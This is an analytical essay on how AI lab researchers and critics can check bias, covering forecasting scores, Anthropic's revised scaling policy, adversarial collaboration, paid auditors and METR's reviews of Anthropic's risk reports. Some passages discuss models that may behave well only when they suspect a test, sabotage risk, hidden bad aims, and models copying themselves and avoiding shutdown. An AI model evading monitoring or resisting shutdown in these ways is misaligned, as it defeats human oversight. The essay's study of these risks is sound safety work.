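The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose an insider gives a serious incident a 10% chance and a critic gives it 40%.

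| | Insider (10%) | Critic (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| The incident happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| No incident happens | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

If the year passes without an incident, the insider has the better score, but this is weak evidence that 10% was the better estimate. A year without an incident had a 90% chance if the insider was right and a 60% chance if the critic was, so the Bayes factor is 1.5. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the insider's a 60% chance. An incident would be stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4 in the critic's favor, but it would still leave a 20% chance that the insider's estimate was right.

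Ten questions with these same forecasts would be more informative. The insider would have the better average score if two or fewer of the ten events happened, and otherwise the critic would. If each event had a 40% chance of happening, the insider would still score better about 17% of the time, compared with 60% on a single question. This assumes the events are independent, which they may not be at a single lab, because one security weakness could lead to several incidents.

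The Brier score does little to discourage a forecaster from slightly misreporting her beliefs. She gets the best score on average by reporting what she believes, but if she believes 10% and writes 5% to please her manager, her average score gets worse by only 0.0025. Keeping score is therefore more useful to a researcher checking herself for bias than to a manager who suspects her of it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

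A researcher who forecasts next year's incidents well may still be wrong about whether the lab's long-term plan will work. The best evidence on this comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurate they were on the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172.

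The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

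Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. An insider who always gives disaster a tiny probability can likewise have a good record until a disaster happens.

The institute found no link between how accurately people forecast the resolved questions and how worried they were about the risks facing humanity by 2100. Since only 38 questions had been resolved, and several were about subjects such as the price of hydrogen, the tournament could have missed a modest link. More questions will resolve in 2030. Until then, a good short-term forecasting record gives little support to either an optimistic or a pessimistic long-term view of AI.

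The researcher can still use her record to look for bias towards her employer. She could answer the same questions about Anthropic and OpenAI, then check whether she was too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other.

Combining forecasts also helps. The median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median of forecasts from Anthropic staff will keep any bias that most of them share.

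AI forecasters may offer a cheap outside check on a researcher's own forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, so she can look up how well a bot has done before relying on it.

A forecasting bot has no financial or social ties to the lab, so a researcher can use it to check her own forecasts. If the bot's forecast for an incident is 25% and hers is 10%, she should be able to name the inside information that explains the gap. If she can't, she has a reason to raise her estimate. The bot might also be biased, particularly if it runs on a model that Anthropic trained, so she should get forecasts from several companies' models.

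### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A researcher who acts on a condition for leaving could lose her job, whereas she risks little by being honest about a forecast. Anthropic faced a similar problem on a larger scale with its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and release. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

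Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do. The stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to follow them when it can be confident that its competitors are too. Its own plans became public goals, and it will grade its progress towards them.

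Anthropic said in its announcement that the capability levels had been much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

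Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that under the old commitment, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

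This is an unusually direct account of a motive for bias in a lab's safety assessments. Its source has a large stake in Anthropic, and the account supports the change he wanted, but it also makes the company look worse. It suggests that a commitment with a severe penalty can shift bias to the earlier judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold, because people who can't avoid the penalty after a crossing have a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed.

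Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin listed the change among his complaints about the company. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had needed the flexibility. Another critic objected that Anthropic's leaders talk about competitive pressure as if nobody could change it, when they could argue more for a pause that binds everyone.

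The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky points out that METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks, as long as it said so openly. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression of a firmer commitment. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of these policies, which said that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thought it would be odd to read that as "unless others don't delay".

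By the standards of preregistration, Anthropic did better than most of the psychologists Claesen and colleagues checked, because it announced the change and gave its reasons. It also acted before declaring that any model had crossed the higher thresholds. But it already had a good idea of the likely outcome. Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready without a pause or something close to one. A commitment is meant to stop a company from backing out because following through is about to become hard. Still, if Karnofsky is right that a pause by Anthropic alone would have done little good, keeping this commitment would have been a mistake.

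Critics need dated records too. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in Anthropic's policy. Commenters on Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then argued over how anyone could know that he never had, since memory is unreliable and easily distorted by hindsight. If he had published a forecast in 2023 that Anthropic would drop the commitment before it had to pause, nobody would have needed to rely on memory.

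### Karnofsky's objection to a fixed threshold

Before the policy changed, an interviewer asked Karnofsky how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic should stop and call on other labs to stop too. Speaking only for himself, he answered that capability was the wrong test, because he would see no reason to pause over a very powerful model if there were a strong case that it was safe. He said he would refuse to take part if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of harmful goals.

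He thought the hard cases lay in between, where a model might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could tell. In those cases, he would ask what a pause would achieve. An announcement by Anthropic might lead governments to regulate or other labs to stop, or people might laugh at it and keep racing. He didn't think he could settle that in advance with a test score.

These are good reasons for a company not to commit to one number. But they make the decision depend on a political guess, and bias can easily affect that guess because there is little direct evidence for it. An employee who doesn't want to stop can nearly always find a reason to think stopping would achieve nothing. Karnofsky could limit this bias by saying now what he would accept as a concrete sign that a model has harmful goals, and which political conditions would make a pause worthwhile.

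### Conditions for one researcher

The argument about competitors is weaker for an individual. If Anthropic pauses, a rival may overtake it, but if the researcher resigns, Anthropic loses one of about 5,300 employees. Someone less careful may replace her, which is a reason to think hard about what would justify leaving, but she can still write those conditions down.

One example is Carlsmith's condition that he can do the public writing he wants. Only he can tell whether Anthropic has broken it, and he could gradually come to want less. A friend could more easily check a condition for leaving such as "I publish fewer than four essays in a year, or Anthropic blocks one."

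A researcher might write, "If Anthropic releases a model after its own evaluators have advised in writing that it be delayed, I will raise an objection with the board within two weeks. If this happens again, I will resign within three months." She would hear about both events, and she could recognize them without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

For less clear events, she could commit to explaining herself instead of resigning. If Anthropic weakens another safety commitment, for example, she would have 30 days to write to a named friend outside the lab and explain why she is staying. Writing an awkward letter is easier than resigning, so she has less reason to pretend that the event hasn't happened. Karnofsky noticed something similar at Anthropic after it published a report on its safeguards. When staff proposed changing the safeguards, people often pointed out that the company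 would have to explain the change in the next update, and he thought this discouraged changes that would increase the risk.

She may have good reasons to revise her conditions, as Anthropic believed it had. She could require herself to wait three months and tell the friend who holds the list before making any change. The friend should also know when she can next sell shares, because if a condition requires her to resign a month before she can sell another 35% of her stock, she will probably think of a reason to wait.

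## Working with an opponent: adversarial collaboration

A critic who thinks Anthropic is reckless would hold the researcher to her list of conditions, while a friend may be too kind to do so. The critic would also know which flaws to look for in her evidence. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what its results would mean. This can work even if both sides are biased, because each can refuse a test that favours the other.

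### The procedure

Suppose the researcher thinks a new model is safe to release because it never tried to disable its monitoring in 1,000 test runs. An outside critic objects that the model often wrote that it might be in a test. They could proceed like this:

1. Each writes a summary of the other's view and revises it until the other accepts it.
2. They look for a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change at least one person's mind about the release. Here it might be whether the model behaves as well when it doesn't suspect a test.
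3. They choose an arbiter whom both trust to settle arguments about the design and look after the data.
4. They agree on a test, and each writes down a prediction. In 1,000 more realistic runs, she might expect at most one attempt to disable the monitoring, and the critic at least five. They also need to agree what two, three or four attempts would mean.
5. They publish the results together, whoever was right, and each can add their own interpretation.

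Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman named the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They presented it as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that the psychologists Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already used it to settle a dispute about goal setting.

The 2001 dispute was about a mistake Kahneman had made famous. After reading about Linda, a woman with strong political views, many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued people would stop making the mistake if asked how many women like Linda fit each description. He also thought some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, so he suggested two clearer phrases. Kahneman agreed with Hertwig's prediction for one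 phrase but not the other, and Barbara Mellers arbitrated.

Asking about numbers of people did not by itself remove the mistake, whatever the wording. With Hertwig's phrases, the mistake disappeared only after the experimenters removed the unrelated options from the list. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted this differently. When Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people, they found the mistake again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation about ambiguous wording. People did not make the mistake for a second character, James. So a test that both sides accept can still give a result that later studies don't replicate.

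Kahneman's later work with Gary Klein ended in more agreement. Klein studied experts whose intuitions served them well, while Kahneman was known for showing how intuition fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", they concluded that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is predictable enough to learn from and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn it, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Poker players can meet both conditions, even though luck has a large effect on any one hand.

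A lab researcher who has debugged hundreds of tests may be right to trust her feeling that one is broken, since she usually learns within days whether it was. Nobody has had that kind of practice at judging plans to control superintelligence, so her feeling that Anthropic's plan is sound and the critic's feeling that it is reckless both deserve little weight.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's AI project

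The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk after superforecasters and experts in its 2022 tournament failed to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Half were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other half were researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

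The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Karnofsky. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became hostile. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31.

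The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with this small drop. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups seemed to understand each other. In a final survey, each listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other group's own. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics tended to think that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Herd noticed the same difference in framing between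 Soares and Carlsmith.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped run the project, says he has seen no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Nobody has tried that, but 80 hours is far more than most critics and lab employees spend on each other's arguments.

The project did clarify the groups' disagreement, much of which was about when AI would become dangerous. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and a large fall in human wellbeing, and the median member of the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045,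 while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

### What a crux is worth

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each of the 33, participants estimated how likely the event was, usually by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then worked out how likely each participant would think a catastrophe was if the event did not happen.

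A crux is worth a lot to one person if it could go either way and the answer would change her estimate substantially. Its worth to a pair who disagree is how much closer the answer should bring them on average. By that measure, the best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For a typical pair, whom the organisers called Blake and Yael, the figures were:

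| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR reaches this conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that METR would reach this conclusion at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The organisers combined these figures by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. Blake and Yael should therefore expect a gap of 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, once they know METR's conclusion. That is about 5% smaller than their initial gap. Rosenberg and colleagues get 5.35% because they use a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities.

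Blake and Yael would end up closer only if METR found nothing, because Yael would worry a little less. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake if METR found these abilities. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only in response to important new evidence. A lab employee could ask herself who would change her mind by changing theirs. If she can think only of colleagues at Anthropic, she is relying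 on people who share her interests.

The exercise also showed that some popular arguments would not sway either group. The median member of each would keep the same estimate if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government began to require tests before companies deployed AI systems. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. Neither group expected the outcome to change its view of the danger much. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved one of those problems by proving the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

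These calculations assume that people know what would change their minds, which is doubtful. Members of the concerned group often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet news about policy was the most common reason they gave for lowering them. They also estimated how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. With only 22 participants, chance may also have determined which of several similar cruxes ranked highest.

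### Whether scientists change their minds

Scientists who work with their opponents rarely switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and the other 41% gave more complicated answers. None of the researchers thought the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

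They suggest that motivated reasoning may survive even under these conditions. The results may also have been mixed, and one arbiter thought that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because every respondent came from a project that had produced or nearly produced a publication. Two of its three authors, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, have also promoted the method for years.

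A much larger collaboration in neuroscience had a similar outcome. In April 2025, Nature published the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain is central to this. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and independent laboratories recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images.

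The back of the brain did not show the sustained synchronised activity that integrated information theory predicted. The front mostly did not show the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Leading supporters of both theories kept their views, and the collaboration didn't calm the wider argument. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

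*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from another collaboration on consciousness, explains why such tests can disappoint. When theories try to explain different things, some can predict the result of a particular experiment only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Researchers looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also end up testing a side issue. A lab researcher and a critic could easily agree on a test of today's model. But if they mainly disagree about whether anyone can control superintelligence, either could predict the result wrongly and reasonably keep their opinion.

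The evidence that the method exposes weak arguments is more encouraging. One scientist told Isch and colleagues that the conflict with the rival model was partly due to a choice the scientist's own team had made in analysing its data. Arbiters saw that each team, working alone, would have made choices that led to confident conclusions contradicting the other team's. Most participants thought the joint project was better than their usual work and none thought it was worse, although they were judging their own work. They found it harder than an ordinary project, but 27 of the 29 would do it again, some only with the right opponent.

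Working with a critic may help the researcher discover which parts of her case depend on choices that only a colleague would accept. It is less likely to make either of them switch sides, and she should not expect it to.

Shorter versions of the method may provide some of this benefit. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes a debate about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Kokotajlo and Ball, an AI policy analyst, first argued in the usual way. They then had to make the best case for each other's views, criticise their own arguments and look for a solution. Judging by Babcock's experiments with litigants, criticising their own arguments probably helped more than arguing for each other's views.

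A researcher who can't find a willing opponent could ask two AI systems to argue opposite sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested this on people with strong views about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that they judged disputed claims better after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one. Those claims had known answers, but nobody knows yet whether a lab's long-term safety plan will work.

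### Pairing lab staff with outside critics

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration grouped people by how worried they were about AI, not by employer. DeepMind staff took part only as guests, answering the sceptics' questions. The project therefore can't show how much of the disagreement between lab staff and their critics is due to shares and friendships.

A new project could pair 20 safety evaluators from several labs with 20 outside critics who can interpret test results. Each pair would assess safety reports from the evaluator's lab and a rival lab, and critical reports from the critic's own organisation and a group to which the critic has no ties. If a pair agreed about the rival lab but not about the evaluator's own, the evaluator's loyalty or inside knowledge would be a likely reason. If they disagreed mainly about the report from the critic's organisation, it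 would be worth checking whether the critic's own interests had affected the critic's judgement.

When a theory's main supporters are reluctant to take part, Isch et al. suggest recruiting those supporters' colleagues instead. Hubinger and Hendrycks have both taken public positions on Anthropic that they would find awkward to withdraw, so less prominent members of their teams might make better partners.

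The cruxes should concern the labs and resolve within a year or two. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that her lab's safety plan will fail, and a critic thinks 60%. Their proposed crux is whether outside testers will find a serious flaw that the lab's own report missed. The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the testers will find one. She would raise her estimate of the plan failing to 40% if they did and lower it to 15% if they didn't. The critic thinks there is a 70% chance that the testers will find one, and would move to 66% if they did and 46% if they didn't. The 40-point gap between the evaluator and the critic would shrink to 26 points if the testers found such a flaw and 31 if they didn't, so the two should expect a gap of about 29, which is more than a quarter smaller. The gap would shrink this much because they expect different answers and whoever turned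 out to be wrong would change their estimate a lot.

The critics would need to see confidential results. They could sign an agreement to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details, provided that it left them free to criticise the lab. The lab would have two weeks to ask for deletions from the joint report, and could do so only to protect these secrets and details. The arbiter would read the full version and state publicly whether the deletions changed the report's conclusions. Evaluators would need a written promise that their employer would not punish them for their conclusions, and the arbiter would keep their individual forecasts from their managers.

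The source of the money matters too. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading. Its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, owned a stake in Anthropic at the time. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI and presumably hoped the sceptics would become more worried, but they barely did, so the result shows no sign of the funder's influence.

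A collaboration on a dispute about the labs themselves would need more independence from its funders. The labs and their critics among donors could pay equal amounts in advance to a university, which would choose the staff and pay every participant the same hourly rate. At $150 an hour, 40 people working 60 hours each would cost $360,000, not counting the arbiters. The funders should have no right to stop the work or delay publication, because the losing side would have a reason to use it.

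## Paying critics and outside reviewers, and disclosing interests

A lab that can't find a willing opponent for a joint study could hire a critic instead. But a critic who hopes to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the lab, and in experiments both auditors and forensic experts have favoured whoever hired them. A trial in India suggests that much depends on who chooses the reviewer and who pays.

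### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Normally each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement for two years. They left about half of 473 factories under the old rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team remeasured about a fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

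Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit it had exceeded. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors.

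The plants with the new audits then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator, made most of the cuts.

Many of the Gujarat auditors were probably lying rather than fooling themselves. Duflo and colleagues found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit, which is hard to do by wishful thinking. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about corruption than about motivated reasoning. Random assignment and fixed pay should help with both problems, since they remove the reason to want a particular answer. Rechecking deters liars, but it helps a sincere reviewer only if somebody shows her the errors it finds.

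### What a fund for critics of the labs would need

A fund for critics could copy each part of the trial:

| In Gujarat | What it made harder | In a fund for critics |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Choosing a lenient auditor | A lottery picks the reviewer from a list that labs and their critics have both accepted |
| A fixed fee from a central pool | Earning more by pleasing the client | Labs pay a yearly levy, and reviewers earn the same whatever they conclude |
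| Remeasuring a fifth of the readings | Inventing results | A second team repeats a fifth of the reviews without seeing the first team's answers |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Careless work | Reviewers earn a bonus for finding faults that the fund has planted, and lose some of it for false alarms |

If a second team repeats a randomly chosen fifth of the reviews, a reviewer who slants five reviews in a lab's favour has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them rechecked.

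The deduction for false alarms matters because a fund that pays critics only when they find something wrong gives them a reason to report problems that aren't there. To avoid this bias, the fund would have to pay as much for a careful report that a model is safe as for one that it is dangerous.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so nobody knows which did the most good. A fund that copied only the cheapest part, such as the common pool, might get little of the benefit. The auditors could measure smoke from a chimney, but reviewers can't test an unreleased model without the lab's help, so labs would have to sign contracts that gave access to whichever reviewer the lottery picked. The fund would also need what the auditors had, a regulator with the power to punish. If a lab could ignore a bad review, honest reviewing might not make its models any safer.

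The legal limit is the hardest thing to copy. An engineer can compare a reading with that limit, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about a lab's safety plan, and a recheck would not show which was wrong. The fund would work best for narrow questions, such as whether a lab's tests detect a fault deliberately put into a model.

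### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Labs can also appoint a devil's advocate from their own staff to argue against a plan, whether or not that person believes the argument. Anthropic might ask a colleague of the researcher to argue for delaying the next model.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they received only an expert's recommendation, so an assigned critic seems better than none.

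A sincere critic is probably better still. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member really disagreed with the majority to groups in which one member was told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the group knew the advocate believed what she was saying. In related work, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for their original view.

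One likely reason is that a group doesn't have to take a role-player seriously, because a role-player can't be persuaded and won't be upset if the group ignores the argument. The managers may also feel after the meeting that they have heard the other side. But the discussions Nemeth studied were short and the participants had little at stake, and Nemeth measured the ideas people came up with rather than whether they made the right decision.

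If a lab has to choose whom to pay, it should choose someone who already disagrees with it. Payment doesn't make such a critic insincere, because they held the opinion before they were paid, though a critic who becomes known for one opinion may find it hard to give up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models. A month later, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Hugging Face has its own business interests, but its reviewers would be less likely than most to share the beliefs of Anthropic's staff.

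### The 2022 criticism contest

In 2022 the effective altruism movement held a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest to pay for sincere criticism of its ideas, organisations and research. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes and eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. Most of the judges came from the movement.

The top prizes went to detailed technical work. Alex Bates, a health economist, found weaknesses in the spreadsheet model that the charity evaluator GiveWell used to compare charities. Jennifer Lin reviewed a long report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world. Other prizes went to critiques of particular organisations and of arguments in ethics.

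Mowshowitz complained during the contest that its rules favoured critics who accepted the movement's basic assumptions and wanted to help it do better. The winners are consistent with that, but they could also have won because a technical error, such as a mistake in a spreadsheet, is easier to demonstrate than an error in a whole outlook, even to a judge who would rather not find one.

The best evidence that criticism changed a decision comes from GiveWell. While the contest was open, the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on happiness, argued that GiveWell had overrated treating children for intestinal worms by assuming that the benefits to their later income never fade. GiveWell replied that correcting this would probably lower its estimate of the treatment's value by 10–30%. It gave the institute $20,000, then opened its own contest for critics who could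 change its mind.

The contest had less effect on a problem that turned out to be much bigger. One entry, under the name Sven Rone, argued that the movement's dependence on the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave it a conflict of interest. Rone didn't predict fraud, and nobody seems to have acted on the warning in the ten weeks before Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed and the movement lost a large share of its funding. Reducing that dependence would have meant turning down money, which is much harder than correcting a model.

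Prizes are also a poor way to recruit people who don't already care about the subject. The average entry earned about $350, and more than 300 earned nothing, so someone outside the movement had little reason to spend a month on one. A lab that wanted such people to read its safety case would have to pay them for their time, whether or not they won a prize.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's main outside reviewer is METR, which published several reviews of the company's risk reports in 2026, on terms that changed during the year.

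In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let it read the passages that the public would not see. METR thought Anthropic's report generally presented its evidence clearly, but mainly disputed how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect hidden bad aims in the model.

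METR was harsher in May about a section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research, concluding that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on this evidence alone. It accepted the claim because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of such automation since the model's release, also suggested that the model couldn't automate research.

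METR published its original review alongside a review of a version that Anthropic planned to correct, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. A researcher who asks a critic to read her draft could do the same by keeping the drafts from before and after the criticism.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. They disclosed this at the top of the review. Even an unused veto can influence a review, though, because reviewers may avoid writing what they expect the company to cut.

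By then Anthropic had announced that it would give a METR team better terms, with access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It doesn't apply the share rule to its own staff who test its models, although Scholl's argument for paying evaluators in cash is about those staff.

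The largest review so far came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

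In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private wording. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

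Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Karnofsky had described strong pressure under the company's earlier policy to declare that its models fell short of a threshold, and such pressure would lead a company to describe a close result in the more favorable way. An outsider could notice this only by reading both versions.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is more independent.

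### Who funds METR, and how independent it is

METR has told reporters that it takes no funding from frontier labs. It did not charge Anthropic for the November assessment, which contradicts kevinnbass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, the units by which AI companies bill for use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

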